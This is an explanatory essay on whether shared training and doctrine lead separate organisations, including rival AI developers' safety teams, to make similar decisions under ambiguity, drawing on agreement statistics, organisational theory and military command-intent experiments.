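# Do shared training and doctrine make separate organisations judge alike under ambiguity?

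## What the question means and how agreement is measured

People who work for separate organisations often share an education, and researchers in several fields have asked whether that is enough to make their employers act alike. The question now arises in AI development. Suppose two rival companies each have a safety team that assesses a model's dangers and advises on or decides its safeguards. In the same month, each team tests a new model and gets the same inconclusive result. In a small trial, volunteers who had the model's help were somewhat better at planning a dangerous laboratory procedure than volunteers who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. Each team must say whether its company should release the model or restrict it. Neither team can instruct the other, and no authority oversees both, but many of their members took the same courses and read the same papers. Will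 the teams make the same decision, and if so, will their shared education be the reason?

### The terms

*Shared training* means education or instruction that members of separate organisations have all received, such as a degree, a fellowship or a week of exercises. *Doctrine* is an authoritative body of principles on how to act, written or taught, which leaves its application to judgement. Both the word and the definition come from the armed forces. Commander Shannon Wells, a former doctrine officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, quotes the alliance's version, in which doctrine is "authoritative, but requires judgement in application". The American wording on a slide from the Navy Warfare Development Command (2001) is almost identical. If two organisations obeyed a rule that left nothing to judgement, they would agree, but their agreement would not show that they judge alike.

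The same slide includes a much older statement of what doctrine is for. Dudley Knox, an American naval officer, wrote in 1915 that it should let subordinate commanders act promptly and in harmony "without the necessity for referring each decision to superior authority". Knox believed that command systems break down in combat, as CIMSEC's *Initiative of the Subordinate* recounts, and that no signal or radio message could hold a large fleet together. He didn't think common manuals would be enough either. In a passage that the naval history site Station HYPO reproduces, he asked for "a common meeting ground of beliefs" about how to apply principles, which he wanted commanders to have before the war began. His approach still relied partly on command, because his captains were to act in line with the intentions of a commander-in-chief whom they all served. Rival AI developers have no such person,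 and it is an open question how much of the harmony Knox wanted is possible without one.

A *chain of command* is a line of authority through which one person can order others to act and settle their disagreements. Where one exists, units may agree simply because somebody decided for them. *Mission focus* is commitment to a common purpose that members put above narrower tasks or interests. People often acquire it where they train, but organisations can share a mission focus without sharing training. For example, both safety teams may care more about preventing a catastrophe than about launch dates and still disagree over whether this model could cause one.

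*Ambiguity* covers two different situations. In the first, the evidence is weak, for example because a trial had thirty volunteers when three hundred would have answered the question. In the second, the facts are clear but how to classify them is not. For example, everyone accepts that the model saved the volunteers two days of work, but nobody can say whether that amounts to the "significant help" at which company policy requires a restriction, and a larger trial wouldn't settle it. Shared training could plausibly affect judgments in either situation, by providing a common method for weighing thin evidence or a common set of examples of what counts. A study that finds agreement on weak evidence therefore doesn't show agreement on unclear categories.

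### Other reasons why two teams might agree

If both teams restrict the model, there are at least four possible explanations besides shared training. The evidence may have been clearer than it looked, so that any competent team would have restricted the model. The companies may have hired similar people, who were already cautious before they were trained. One team may have heard what the other did and followed. Or the two companies may face the same incentives, with the same regulator and the same newspapers watching for mistakes.

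Statisticians who study social networks have worked on this problem for years. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with the question parents ask children: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They list six reasons why a boy named Ian might jump after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him, or infected him with a parasite that suppresses fear. The boys may have become friends because both liked jumping off bridges, through a club for thrill-seekers, or because of a shared but unrecorded taste for risk. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian on the bridge if Ian is following Joey's example, but not if they merely share a temperament. Similarly, anyone who wants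 to change what two developers do needs to know whether persuading one will also change what the other does.

The paper's main result is that researchers cannot use records of behaviour to separate influence from *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties, unless they make strong assumptions. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his hidden traits. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence of Ian's traits, which affect what Ian does next. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never saw it. Similarly, one safety team's decision in spring can predict another's in autumn even if neither copied the other. Researchers can solve this problem by measuring the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that drives either the behaviour or the tie. Shalizi and Thomas also describe a simpler check, which is to find a third person who resembles Ian as closely as Joey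 does but could not have influenced him. Any link between that person's behaviour and Ian's comes from similarity, and if the link between Joey's and Ian's is stronger, the excess is presumably influence.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term "environmental confounding" for shared incentives. People with ties to one another also tend to share surroundings, which can push them all the same way. The economist Charles Manski calls these "correlated effects".

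Knowing exactly who took which course may not be enough to isolate its effect either. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, modelled each person's behaviour as depending partly on their own attributes and partly on the average behaviour of a group. In an invented example, a group of safety teams all take one course. If the course adds two points of caution and the teams ignore one another, their average caution is 2. If the course adds only one point, but each team also adds half of the group's average, the average is still 2, because 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. In general, a direct effect γ with imitation of strength β gives an average of γ / (1 − β), and infinitely many pairs of γ and β give the same average. A researcher who sees only that average cannot tell how much of it came from the course and how much from the teams' influence on each other. Manski thought this was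 why economists and sociologists could go on holding opposite views of social influence.

To isolate the effect of training, a researcher would have to control who gets it. Within each of several organisations, the researcher would randomly assign half the participants to course A and half to course B, which is of equal length and quality but teaches different principles. Everyone would then judge the same deliberately ambiguous written case without talking to each other, and the researcher would count how often pairs from different organisations agree. If pairs who took the same course agree more often than mixed pairs, the content of the training made the difference. Random assignment controls for prior similarity, keeping participants from talking prevents copying, and each employer's incentives affect both groups equally. The researcher could also include people who took neither course.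 If they agree as often as the others, the case was clear after all. A fellowship that selects its students cannot supply this comparison, however many graduates it places, because it may have chosen people who already thought alike.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two teams choose the same option. Some of those matches come free. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two coins: toss both together many times, and they will match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is a measure of agreement beyond chance. If P_o is the proportion of cases on which the teams agree and P_e the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

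κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Agreement "by chance" is the agreement expected if each team kept its own overall rate of restriction but assigned restrictions without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

Take two imaginary pairs of safety teams, each pair judging 100 models.

| | First pair | Second pair |
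|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 40 | 5 |
| Both release | 40 | 85 |
| Only one team restricts | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | 0.44 |

In the first pair, each team restricts half of the models. They would both restrict 25 models by chance (0.5 × 0.5) and both release another 25, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. In the second pair, each team releases 90 models. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

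So the second pair agrees more often than the first, but its agreement is less of an improvement on chance. Two teams that each released nine models in ten, independently and at random, could expect to agree on 82% of them. The second pair agreed on 90%, gaining 8 of the 18 percentage points available above chance, while the first pair gained 30 out of 50. The gap is clearer in the restrictions, which matter most to anyone worried about dangerous models. When one team in the first pair restricts a model, its counterpart does the same in 40 cases out of 50, compared with 5 out of 10 in the second pair.

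Some statisticians would dispute the ranking. The second pair's figures match one of fourteen tables on which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several measures of agreement. That table scores 0.80 and 0.88 on two alternatives to kappa, while the first pair scores 0.6 on both, which reverses the order. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat the low kappa as a paradox caused by lopsided totals, and they recommend a different index, on which the table also scores 0.88. The raw percentage, or an index close to it, is enough to predict how often two teams will do the same thing. Kappa is the better guide to whether they pick out the same models as dangerous, preferably alongside the separate figure for restrictions.

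Kappa needs a decent number of cases, though, especially when one decision is rare. Kowalska and colleagues reanalysed a study in which two veterinary eye specialists of similar expertise judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. Both used the same written grading scheme, and neither knew the other's verdicts. On left eyes they agreed in 53 of 60 cases (88%), but kappa was only 0.18, because they both rejected just one of the eight eyes that at least one of them rejected. On right eyes they agreed in 57 of 58 cases, and kappa was 0.91. The specialists probably didn't understand right eyes so much better than left ones. A handful of verdicts moved the figure, and the confidence interval for the left eyes ran from just below zero to 0.38. AI developers decide on only a few major models a year, so a kappa calculated from their record could vary just as widely.

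Verbal labels for kappa also deserve some suspicion. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out one strict scale on which 0.44 is "weak" agreement and 0.6 is "moderate", but Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

### Averages, spread and accuracy

Training can change every team's judgement without bringing the teams closer to agreement. Suppose five teams put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. After a course on how such models have gone wrong, their estimates are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average has risen by 20 points, but the spread is unchanged. A different course might instead leave the average at 30 and narrow the spread, with estimates of 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34.

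Yes-or-no decisions can hide this difference or even reverse it. Suppose every team restricts when its estimate is 30 per cent or above (in practice this threshold varies with what each organisation stands to lose by acting). Before any course, three teams restrict and two release, so 4 of the 10 possible pairs of teams agree. After the alarming course, all five restrict and all 10 pairs agree, although the spread of estimates is unchanged. After the narrowing course, the teams again divide three against two and only 4 pairs agree, although their estimates are now five times closer together. A researcher who saw only the decisions would wrongly conclude that the alarming course had brought the teams' judgements closer together. Even the unanimity after that course would give way to the old division if the teams assessed a milder model that lowered every estimate by 20 points. Studies are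 therefore much more useful when they record the estimates as well as the decisions.

Equal averages do not prove agreement either. In another table that Shankar and Bangdiwala examined, each rater says yes to half of the cases, but the two raters give the same answer only half the time, and kappa is zero.

Agreement is also different from accuracy. Statisticians often use *reliability* for the match between one rater and another and *validity* for the match between a rater and a trusted standard. Two teams that are each right four times in five, with independent mistakes, will agree on about 68% of yes-or-no cases, and so will two teams that are each wrong four times in five. Teams that learned the same thing from the same teacher may not make independent mistakes, so their agreement can include shared error, meaning mistakes they both make because of what they were taught. Comparison with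 a trusted standard would reveal these mistakes, but safety decisions often lack one. For example, when a company restricts a model and nothing bad happens, outsiders seldom learn whether the restriction was necessary.

Manski named three sources of evidence on social influence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, the reasons people give for what they do, and records of what they did. Work on shared training draws on all three, and each kind of study has its own limits. Theory can show how training might align decisions, provided its assumptions hold. Experiments can show that a course caused agreement, though usually among people with little at stake. Giving trained professionals the same case shows how far they agree, but without an untrained group for comparison it shows little about why. Natural experiments, in which people change employers or a rule changes for outside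 reasons, offer the best chance outside the laboratory of separating the effects of schooling from those of the employer. Military and civil histories cover decisions with lives at stake, but historians choose their episodes knowing how they ended, and participants can be mistaken about their own reasons. The record of the AI developers bears most directly on the two safety teams, but it is short, and all four rival explanations could apply at once.

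## Theories of how training aligns decisions made apart

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist, worked out the basic mechanism in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He treated a decision as a conclusion that people draw from premises. Some premises are facts, which people can check, and others are values, which they can only adopt. Whoever supplies the premises can strongly influence the conclusion, even from far away.

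Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior* reproduces Simon's example of a public park foreman, who can cut grass, plant, mend roads or clean up. His values are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use that law and society set for parks, and his facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. Two foremen in different cities with the same values and facts should spend the morning much the same way, even if neither knows of the other.

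Simon listed training as one of several influences on decisions, along with authority, loyalty to the organisation, the pursuit of efficiency, and advice and information. He saw it as a substitute for orders, because people who have learned how to decide need fewer instructions. Training can supply facts, a way of framing problems, approved solutions, or values. An approved solution helps only if somebody foresaw the case, so framing and values probably matter more under ambiguity.

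A college could teach both foremen the same methods and perhaps the same standards of tidiness, but not give them the same budget, which comes from the city. Simon wrote mostly about single organisations, whose managers can coordinate all the premises. Separate employers share only the premises that come from outside, and each adds its own.

### Culture in place of supervision

In 1987 the psychologist Karl Weick applied similar reasoning to organisations where a mistake can kill people, using examples from air traffic control and NASA. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019) summarises his article, and Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, quotes its central argument at length. Weick thought that an organisation that wants its units to work independently must first centralise, so that everyone learns the same premises and assumptions. Their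 separate decisions will then fit together, and "compliance occurs without surveillance". Rules and hierarchies, by contrast, need constant checking and are poor guides to an unprecedented emergency. Denison (1989) calls the broader idea, that internalised values coordinate people better than explicit rules, the consistency hypothesis.

Reason connects the argument with a Berkeley group's field research on an American aircraft carrier and an air traffic control centre. On an ordinary day both were bureaucratic, and staff had little to decide except which standard procedure to apply. When some 70 of the carrier's 90 aircraft were out on missions, authority moved to the people with the relevant skill. Senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders and guided lieutenants, and authority followed rank again when the pace dropped. The group also studied a Californian nuclear power plant, where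 many operators and supervisors had served in the nuclear Navy. Reason doubts that this was a coincidence. The plant is especially relevant because these staff brought a common education into a separate, civilian organisation.

However, the carrier and the control centre each had a clear line of authority, and supervisors monitored work closely and investigated errors at once. Shared premises may have let people act quickly when there was no time to ask, but nobody observed what the same people would have done without the monitoring. Selection is also a problem. In Besley and Persson's economic model in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, leaders are more likely to delegate when the prevailing culture already matches their own aims. If real leaders behave that way, units that coordinate well with little supervision may have needed little from the start.

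### What held the forest rangers together

Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) is a detailed study of five US Forest Service rangers who worked in different parts of the country and still decided much as headquarters wished. According to Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, the rangers could easily have gone their own way, because communication was difficult, commercial firms wanted the timber and other resources, and the rangers had preferences of their own. Yet the Service remained strongly unified.

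Part of Kaufman's explanation is that headquarters made many decisions before they were needed. Kaufman called such decisions "preformed". *Procedural Devices for Preforming Decisions*, one of the book's chapters, describes how officials anticipated the kinds of events that rangers would meet and laid down a course of action for each. The ranger had to determine "only into what category a particular circumstance falls", and then follow the steps. Classifying an odd case could still be hard, because a manual gives the least help when two categories both seem to fit.

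Training was one of many controls. The table of contents, as reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, lists at least fourteen, including the preformed decisions, workload plans, procedures for settling disputes, reports, official diaries, inspections, public appeals, transfers and sanctions. Post-entry training appears in a later chapter, between "Selecting Men Who Fit" and building identification with the Service. Kaufman thought that rangers needed both the will and the capacity to conform, because an eager ranger without technical knowledge would botch the job, and a skilled one who opposed the policy could do as much damage.

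Kaufman's study can't show how much of the unity would have survived without the inspectors, because all five rangers worked under the whole set of controls. Rival employers could recruit from the same schools, teach the same methods and encourage devotion to the same purpose. People also move between them, much as Kaufman's rangers were transferred, though nobody plans the moves. But no common office reads both sides' diaries or settles their disputes. If those controls produced most of the unity in the Forest Service, its example gives little reason to hope that education alone will align separate companies.

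### Professions and expert communities

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that separate organisations in the same field become similar because of pressure from the state and the professions, which had replaced the competitive market as the main source of that pressure. They distinguished three processes. Coercive change comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic change is copying, which they expected most from organisations unsure of their goals or methods. Normative change comes through the professions. Universities teach future managers the same things, professional associations keep them in touch, and employers hire from the same pool, until people in similar posts at different organisations are almost interchangeable.

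The normative process comes closest in this literature to a direct claim that shared training makes employers act alike. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes one of the observations behind it. Powell used to see colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. The students might have learned to do this on their course, copied one another, or guessed what interviewers would demand. Even dressed alike, they might have disagreed about whether a particular company was a good investment.

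Coercive, mimetic and normative pressures are hard to tell apart under ambiguity, because uncertainty also encourages copying. Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues applied the pressures separately in an experiment. They asked public employees to choose between two systems that performed equally well, and participants leaned towards the one that the pressure favoured. They tended to do so even when the researchers told them that this option was inferior. Any of the pressures could produce the same choice, so the choice alone wouldn't show which one had caused it. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much professional schooling can do, because a brief appeal to professional opinion is much weaker than years of schooling.

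In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas extended the argument from organisations to governments. He described *epistemic communities*, networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. When officials in several countries face a problem they don't understand, they turn to experts. If those experts belong to the same community, each government receives similar advice, and policies can converge without any government commanding another.

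Haas did not think a common education was enough to form an epistemic community. In his account, economists as a whole are a profession, but a narrower school such as the Keynesians might qualify because its members also agree on how an economy works and what to do about it. Two graduates of one department can belong to opposing schools. In Haas's theory, the experts also need access to people in power. Even a community in full agreement will not align two governments if one ignores it, and the same presumably goes for two companies whose executives can overrule their safety teams.

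### Focal points

Teams might also agree because each wants to do what the other does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) the economist Thomas Schelling considered people who must match each other's choices without communicating, such as two strangers told to meet in New York on a given day with no place or time arranged. They can succeed if one answer stands out to both and each expects it to stand out to the other. Such answers are called *focal points*. The people Schelling asked tended to choose Grand Central Station at noon. They were from New Haven, whose trains arrive at that station. People with a different background might have found a different place obvious. A textbook or a famous case could create focal points for people who have studied it.

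Focal points work differently from Simon's mechanism, in a way researchers could check. On Simon's account, two teams with the same premises will reach similar conclusions even if neither knows the other exists. A focal point requires each team to know, or at least suspect, what the other has learned. It also has nothing to do with accuracy, since Grand Central is a good place to meet only because the other person will be there.

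Rivals also don't always want to make the same choice. Suppose two companies would both prefer to restrict a risky model, provided that the other did the same. A shared doctrine could then help them make the same choice. But if each would rather release its own model while its competitor holds back, knowing what the competitor will do doesn't remove the temptation to release, and may increase it.

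### The same rules and different practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave reasons to expect common teaching to produce similar formal structures rather than the similar behaviour that the theories above predict. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, job titles, programmes and written policies, from what its staff do. Organisations often adopt a structure because the law, public opinion and the professions treat it as proper, and because those that lack it look negligent. A No Smoking sign protects a company from looking negligent whether or not anyone enforces it. Econometric forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody in the firm reads them.

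General rules may not fit particular cases, as when a standard treatment makes little sense for a patient or an official curriculum doesn't suit a class. An organisation that strictly enforced the rules would work badly, but it would lose its standing if it openly dropped them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid both problems by *decoupling*, which means leaving a gap between their formal structure and the work they do. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid close inspection. As a result, organisations in one industry tend to have similar structures but "may show much diversity in actual practice".

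Meyer and Rowan didn't think this was simply hypocrisy. People who believe in the structure often work hard behind it to make things turn out well, and the two sociologists called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". They also expected decoupling to vary. Schools can leave a wider gap between structure and practice than car makers can, because customers and governments can inspect a car but would find it much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Meyer and Rowan grouped research and development units with schools, as organisations whose methods are ambiguous and whose output is hard to appraise. In their article, they proposed studies to test these claims but did not carry them out.

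Professionals have a role in both sociological theories. DiMaggio and Powell expected them to carry the same norms into every organisation that hires them. Meyer and Rowan saw delegating work to professionals as a way for organisations to avoid inspecting it closely. Both could be true. If managers leave hard cases to specialists, the specialists' education might matter more than written policy. Practice would then converge across organisations if the specialists had been taught how to handle such cases. Otherwise, each group would decide them according to local circumstances.

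The safety records of commercial airlines make it hard to believe that similar training guarantees similar conduct. Reason notes that airlines around the world fly much the same aircraft in comparable conditions, with crews, controllers and engineers trained to very similar standards. Yet in 1995 a passenger's chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. Reason credits most of the difference to safety culture, which he thinks consists more of an organisation's shared practices than of its members' values. He allows for differences in wealth but doesn't measure them, and fatal accidents are so rare that luck must explain some of the range. Accident rates also don't measure decisions directly.

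### A model with two teams

A small calculation can show when shared training ought to matter. Teams A and B each begin with an estimate of how dangerous a model is on some agreed scale. A's estimate is m₁ and B's is m₂. Both hold their estimates with *precision* p, where precision is one divided by the variance, so that a higher figure means more confidence. Each team then runs its own test, which has precision s and no bias. If a team's test gives the result x, its best new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

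new estimate = (p × prior estimate + s × x) / (p + s).

Both tests measure the same danger, so on average they give the same result, and the expected gap between the two conclusions is

p(m₁ − m₂) / (p + s).

Suppose A starts at 6 and B at 5, with p = 4, and the true value is 5. If the tests are weak, with s = 1, A can expect to finish at 5.8 and B at 5, so the gap between them falls only from 1 to 0.8. If the tests are strong, with s = 16, A can expect to finish at 5.2 and the gap falls to 0.2. A course that gave both teams the same starting estimate would therefore remove more disagreement when the tests are weak, because strong tests already remove most of it.

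Even then the teams would not agree exactly, because random errors would make their test results differ. If those errors are normally distributed, teams with a common prior finish about 0.23 apart on average, whether the tests are weak or strong. Teams that start one unit apart finish 0.80 apart with weak tests and 0.28 apart with strong ones. The common prior therefore narrows the gap by 0.57 with weak tests but by only 0.05 with strong ones. Researchers who look for an effect of training on easy cases may well find nothing, even if the effect on hard cases is large.

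To make teams judge alike, training would have to teach them both a common starting estimate and how much to trust it. Suppose two teams start at 5 and see a weak test result of 6. A team that gives its starting estimate four times the weight of the result (p = 4) moves to 5.2, while one that weights them equally (p = 1) moves to 5.5.

The shared training would also have to be correct. If the course teaches both teams to start from an estimate of 6 when the truth is 5, weak evidence moves them only to about 5.8. Four fifths of the error in the teaching remains, the same proportion of the teams' disagreement that would have remained without the course. Shared training therefore aligns people most when the evidence is too weak to correct much of what they were wrongly taught.

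### The same estimate and different decisions

Suppose the course has worked perfectly, and both teams put the chance of a loss of 100 at 5%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Delaying release would avoid this loss but cost A's company 2 and B's company 10. So although the teams agree on the size and chance of the loss, A recommends delay because 5 is more than 2, and B recommends release because 5 is less than 10.

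The *decision threshold* is the level of estimated risk at which an organisation acts. Here it equals the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents, which gives 2% for A and 10% for B. The teams will decide differently whenever their shared estimate falls between those figures. Closer agreement about the risk can even cause this difference. Suppose B had put the risk at 12% before the course, so that both teams would have recommended delay. If the course then lowered B's estimate to A's 5%, only A would still recommend it.

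A shared mission could help the teams reach the same decision when shared knowledge doesn't. Much of the loss from a dangerous product may fall on outsiders, and a company that counts only its own share will set its threshold too high. If a shared mission led both teams to count a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, their thresholds would fall to 0.2% and 1%, and both would recommend delay at an estimate of 5%. They would still disagree about risks between 0.2% and 1%, because delay would still cost B's company five times as much. This also assumes that the people who bear the cost of delay let the safety team decide.

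### Shared error

Agreement is most misleading when people have learned the same mistake. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same model in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the mistakes are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

e² + r × e × (1 − e),

where e is the rate at which each reviewer misses dangers and r is the correlation between their errors. With e = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Three times as many dangers get past both of them, although neither reviewer has become any worse.

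On dangerous models, the independent reviewers give the same verdict 68% of the time and the correlated reviewers 84%. An organisation that judged its review process by how often the reviewers agreed would prefer the correlated pair, even though that pair lets more dangerous models through.

Training can make people more accurate as well as more alike. Suppose a course halves the miss rate of each of two reviewers from 20% to 10% but leaves their errors correlated at 0.5. Both would then miss the same danger 5.5% of the time, compared with 4% for two independent reviewers who each miss 20%. At that correlation, each reviewer's miss rate would have to fall below about 7.4% for the trained pair to do better. This comparison matters most where one reviewer is supposed to catch what the other overlooks. Two companies that review only their own products don't check each other's work, so each benefits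 from the lower miss rate. But if their reviewers have learned the same blind spot, both companies can miss the same kind of danger at once.

### Disagreement over categories

The model's teams don't watch each other, so it leaves out copying and the search for a focal point. It also assumes that the teams run equally good tests, whereas training may well affect which tests people think of running. And people don't usually combine old beliefs and new evidence by the model's formula.

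The theory's most serious omission is disagreement about what is being measured. It assumes that both teams share a scale, so even if they disagree about whether the danger is a 5 or a 6, enough evidence will always bring them together. Evidence can't do that when the category is unclear, as with the policy on "significant help" and the model that saved volunteers two days of work. If A counts a saving of one day as significant and B requires at least three, raising s won't settle their disagreement, because both teams already know that the model saved two days.

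Kaufman's rangers faced a version of this problem whenever an event fitted two headings in the manual, but their superiors could choose between them. Without a superior, a more detailed definition may help, though it can't cover every case, and teachers can add examples. Weick, whom Reason also quotes, thought that organisations became more reliable when their members told stories about past errors, because people then knew more about what could go wrong and how others had handled it. He was thinking of hazards too dangerous to learn about by trial and error, but old cases could work equally well for teaching the meaning of a vague word. Two teams that had studied the same fifty cases of "significant" and "insignificant" help might classify a new case alike. Each team would then add cases from its own files, and unless they exchanged them, the teams could come to use the words differently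 while still quoting the same definition.

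## Experiments with commanders, teams and coordination games

To make separated units act alike, armies use schooling and also write down some of Simon's premises before an operation. *Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. The US Army put the idea into its doctrine in 1982 and teaches officers to write such statements. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer and later a professor at West Point, ran a simulation to test whether subordinates could act on them.

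### Four battalions and thirty-two decisions

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a study of four active-duty battalions, each with four company commanders. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff turned it into their own order, with a statement of intent. The company commanders then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander. Each stage took a week, and the company commanders thought they were only practising how to write orders.

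An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped a company from completing its mission, although it could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the second, the company completed its mission more easily than expected, and its commander had to decide what to do next. The battalion's intent statement had enough information to help with both. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his subordinates to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether their decisions matched his intent.

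Sixteen company commanders made a decision on each of two reports, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53%). Shattuck and Woods thought six of the 17 should not count. In three, the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34%) matched.

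The 34% measures shared understanding. Including the three lucky matches gives 14 out of 32, or 44%, which measures only how often separate units do the same thing. Neither figure can be converted to a kappa because the officers could propose any action they liked, which leaves no way to calculate how often two of them would have chosen the same one by chance.

Shattuck's sample was also small. If the 32 decisions had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around 34% would run from about 20% to 52%. But each officer made two of them, and only four battalion commanders set the standard, so the real uncertainty is larger.

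Even the top of that range is low for people with so much in common. The officers had trained in the same Army's schools and used the same doctrine. Each company commander also worked for the superior whose wishes he was trying to predict, had that superior's written order, and had recently explained his own plan to him. Safety teams at rival companies share training and doctrine at most. However, Shattuck chose situations in which the plan was no longer useful, and the officers might have agreed far more often in ordinary ones. He also compared subordinates with their superior. Comparing company commanders from different battalions would be more relevant to separate organisations, but each battalion had its own order and reports.

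### What the successful commanders did

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed to match it generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some misjudged tactics, including one who wanted to move his unit when there wasn't enough time to do so. A few wouldn't act without more information. Others had information about the enemy and didn't use it, or kept to their assigned mission while a crisis next to them put the whole operation at risk.

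Reading the intent statement may have produced the better decisions, or more capable officers may have been more likely both to consult the order and to choose well. Several of the failures had little to do with intent, since an officer who knows exactly what his superior wants can still get the timing wrong.

Some company commanders had worked for their battalion commander for a week and others for as long as 21 months, but the longer-serving ones did not appear to match him more often. With only sixteen people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that people who work side by side will pick up one another's judgement without trying.

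Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about what doctrinal terms such as "delay" meant. An officer who thinks it means holding a line until a certain hour will behave differently from one who thinks it means giving ground slowly, and neither may notice the difference until the fighting starts. This is the same problem of unclear categories, even though the commanders had learned the term from the same institution. A common vocabulary can make the problem harder to spot, because two people who use the same term have less reason to ask each other what it means.

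Shattuck and Woods attributed part of the result to how commanders wrote their statements of intent. Doctrine called for a description of what the unit had to achieve, but the statements often laid down a detailed route, which is no help once an unforeseen obstacle blocks it. Shattuck describes a training exercise in which a brigade commander had written a long statement, mostly instructions to each unit. When a subordinate asked him to clarify a task, he replied in some frustration that if this one thing went wrong, another task force would not get through, which arguably conveyed his intent better than the written statement.

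### Stating values and talking through cases

A statement of priorities might work better than detailed instructions when circumstances change. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested this idea with a simulated law enforcement task. They asked people to rank possible courses of action, then used the correlation between the commander's ranking and a subordinate's to measure how closely their interpretations matched.

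A ranking reveals more than a single choice does. One common measure of rank correlation, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of options and d is the difference between the two ranks that an option receives. Suppose a commander ranks five options from A, the best, to E. One subordinate swaps A and B and leaves the rest alone, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. Another puts A first but reverses the other four, so Σd² = 20 and ρ = 0. If all five options are available, the second subordinate makes the commander's choice and the first doesn't. But if events rule out A and B, the first subordinate picks C, as the commander would, while the second picks E, the commander's last choice. Counting matched decisions on the original problem would have favoured the wrong subordinate.

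Winner and colleagues compared two kinds of intent statement, one giving the values by which subordinates should set priorities and the other giving the commander's preferred actions. When missions changed unexpectedly, the statement of values produced closer agreement. This fits Simon's theory, in which an approved solution helps only if somebody foresaw the case. But the task still had a commander, whose values determined what counted as a good answer. Rival employers could publish similar statements of values, but no one would have the authority to say which employer had applied them correctly.

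Leaders can also convey priorities by discussing examples. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a folding card that helps an Army leader run such a discussion. The leader invents a scenario, asks "what if" questions about it, and explains why an answer does or doesn't fit the intent. In one sample scenario, the intent is "Mission first. People always." A soldier back from leave reports seeing a colleague's wife flirting with other men, and asks whether to tell the colleague, whose marriage is already in trouble. Subordinates can't work out the answer from the slogan alone, so they have to learn how their leader weighs its two halves.

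The researchers tried the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some teams were existing units, and in others the researchers assigned members and leaders at random. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire were significantly closer to their leader's than they had been beforehand, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about what the leader wanted. An hour of deliberate discussion may therefore produce some agreement that months of ordinary contact did not produce in Shattuck's battalions.

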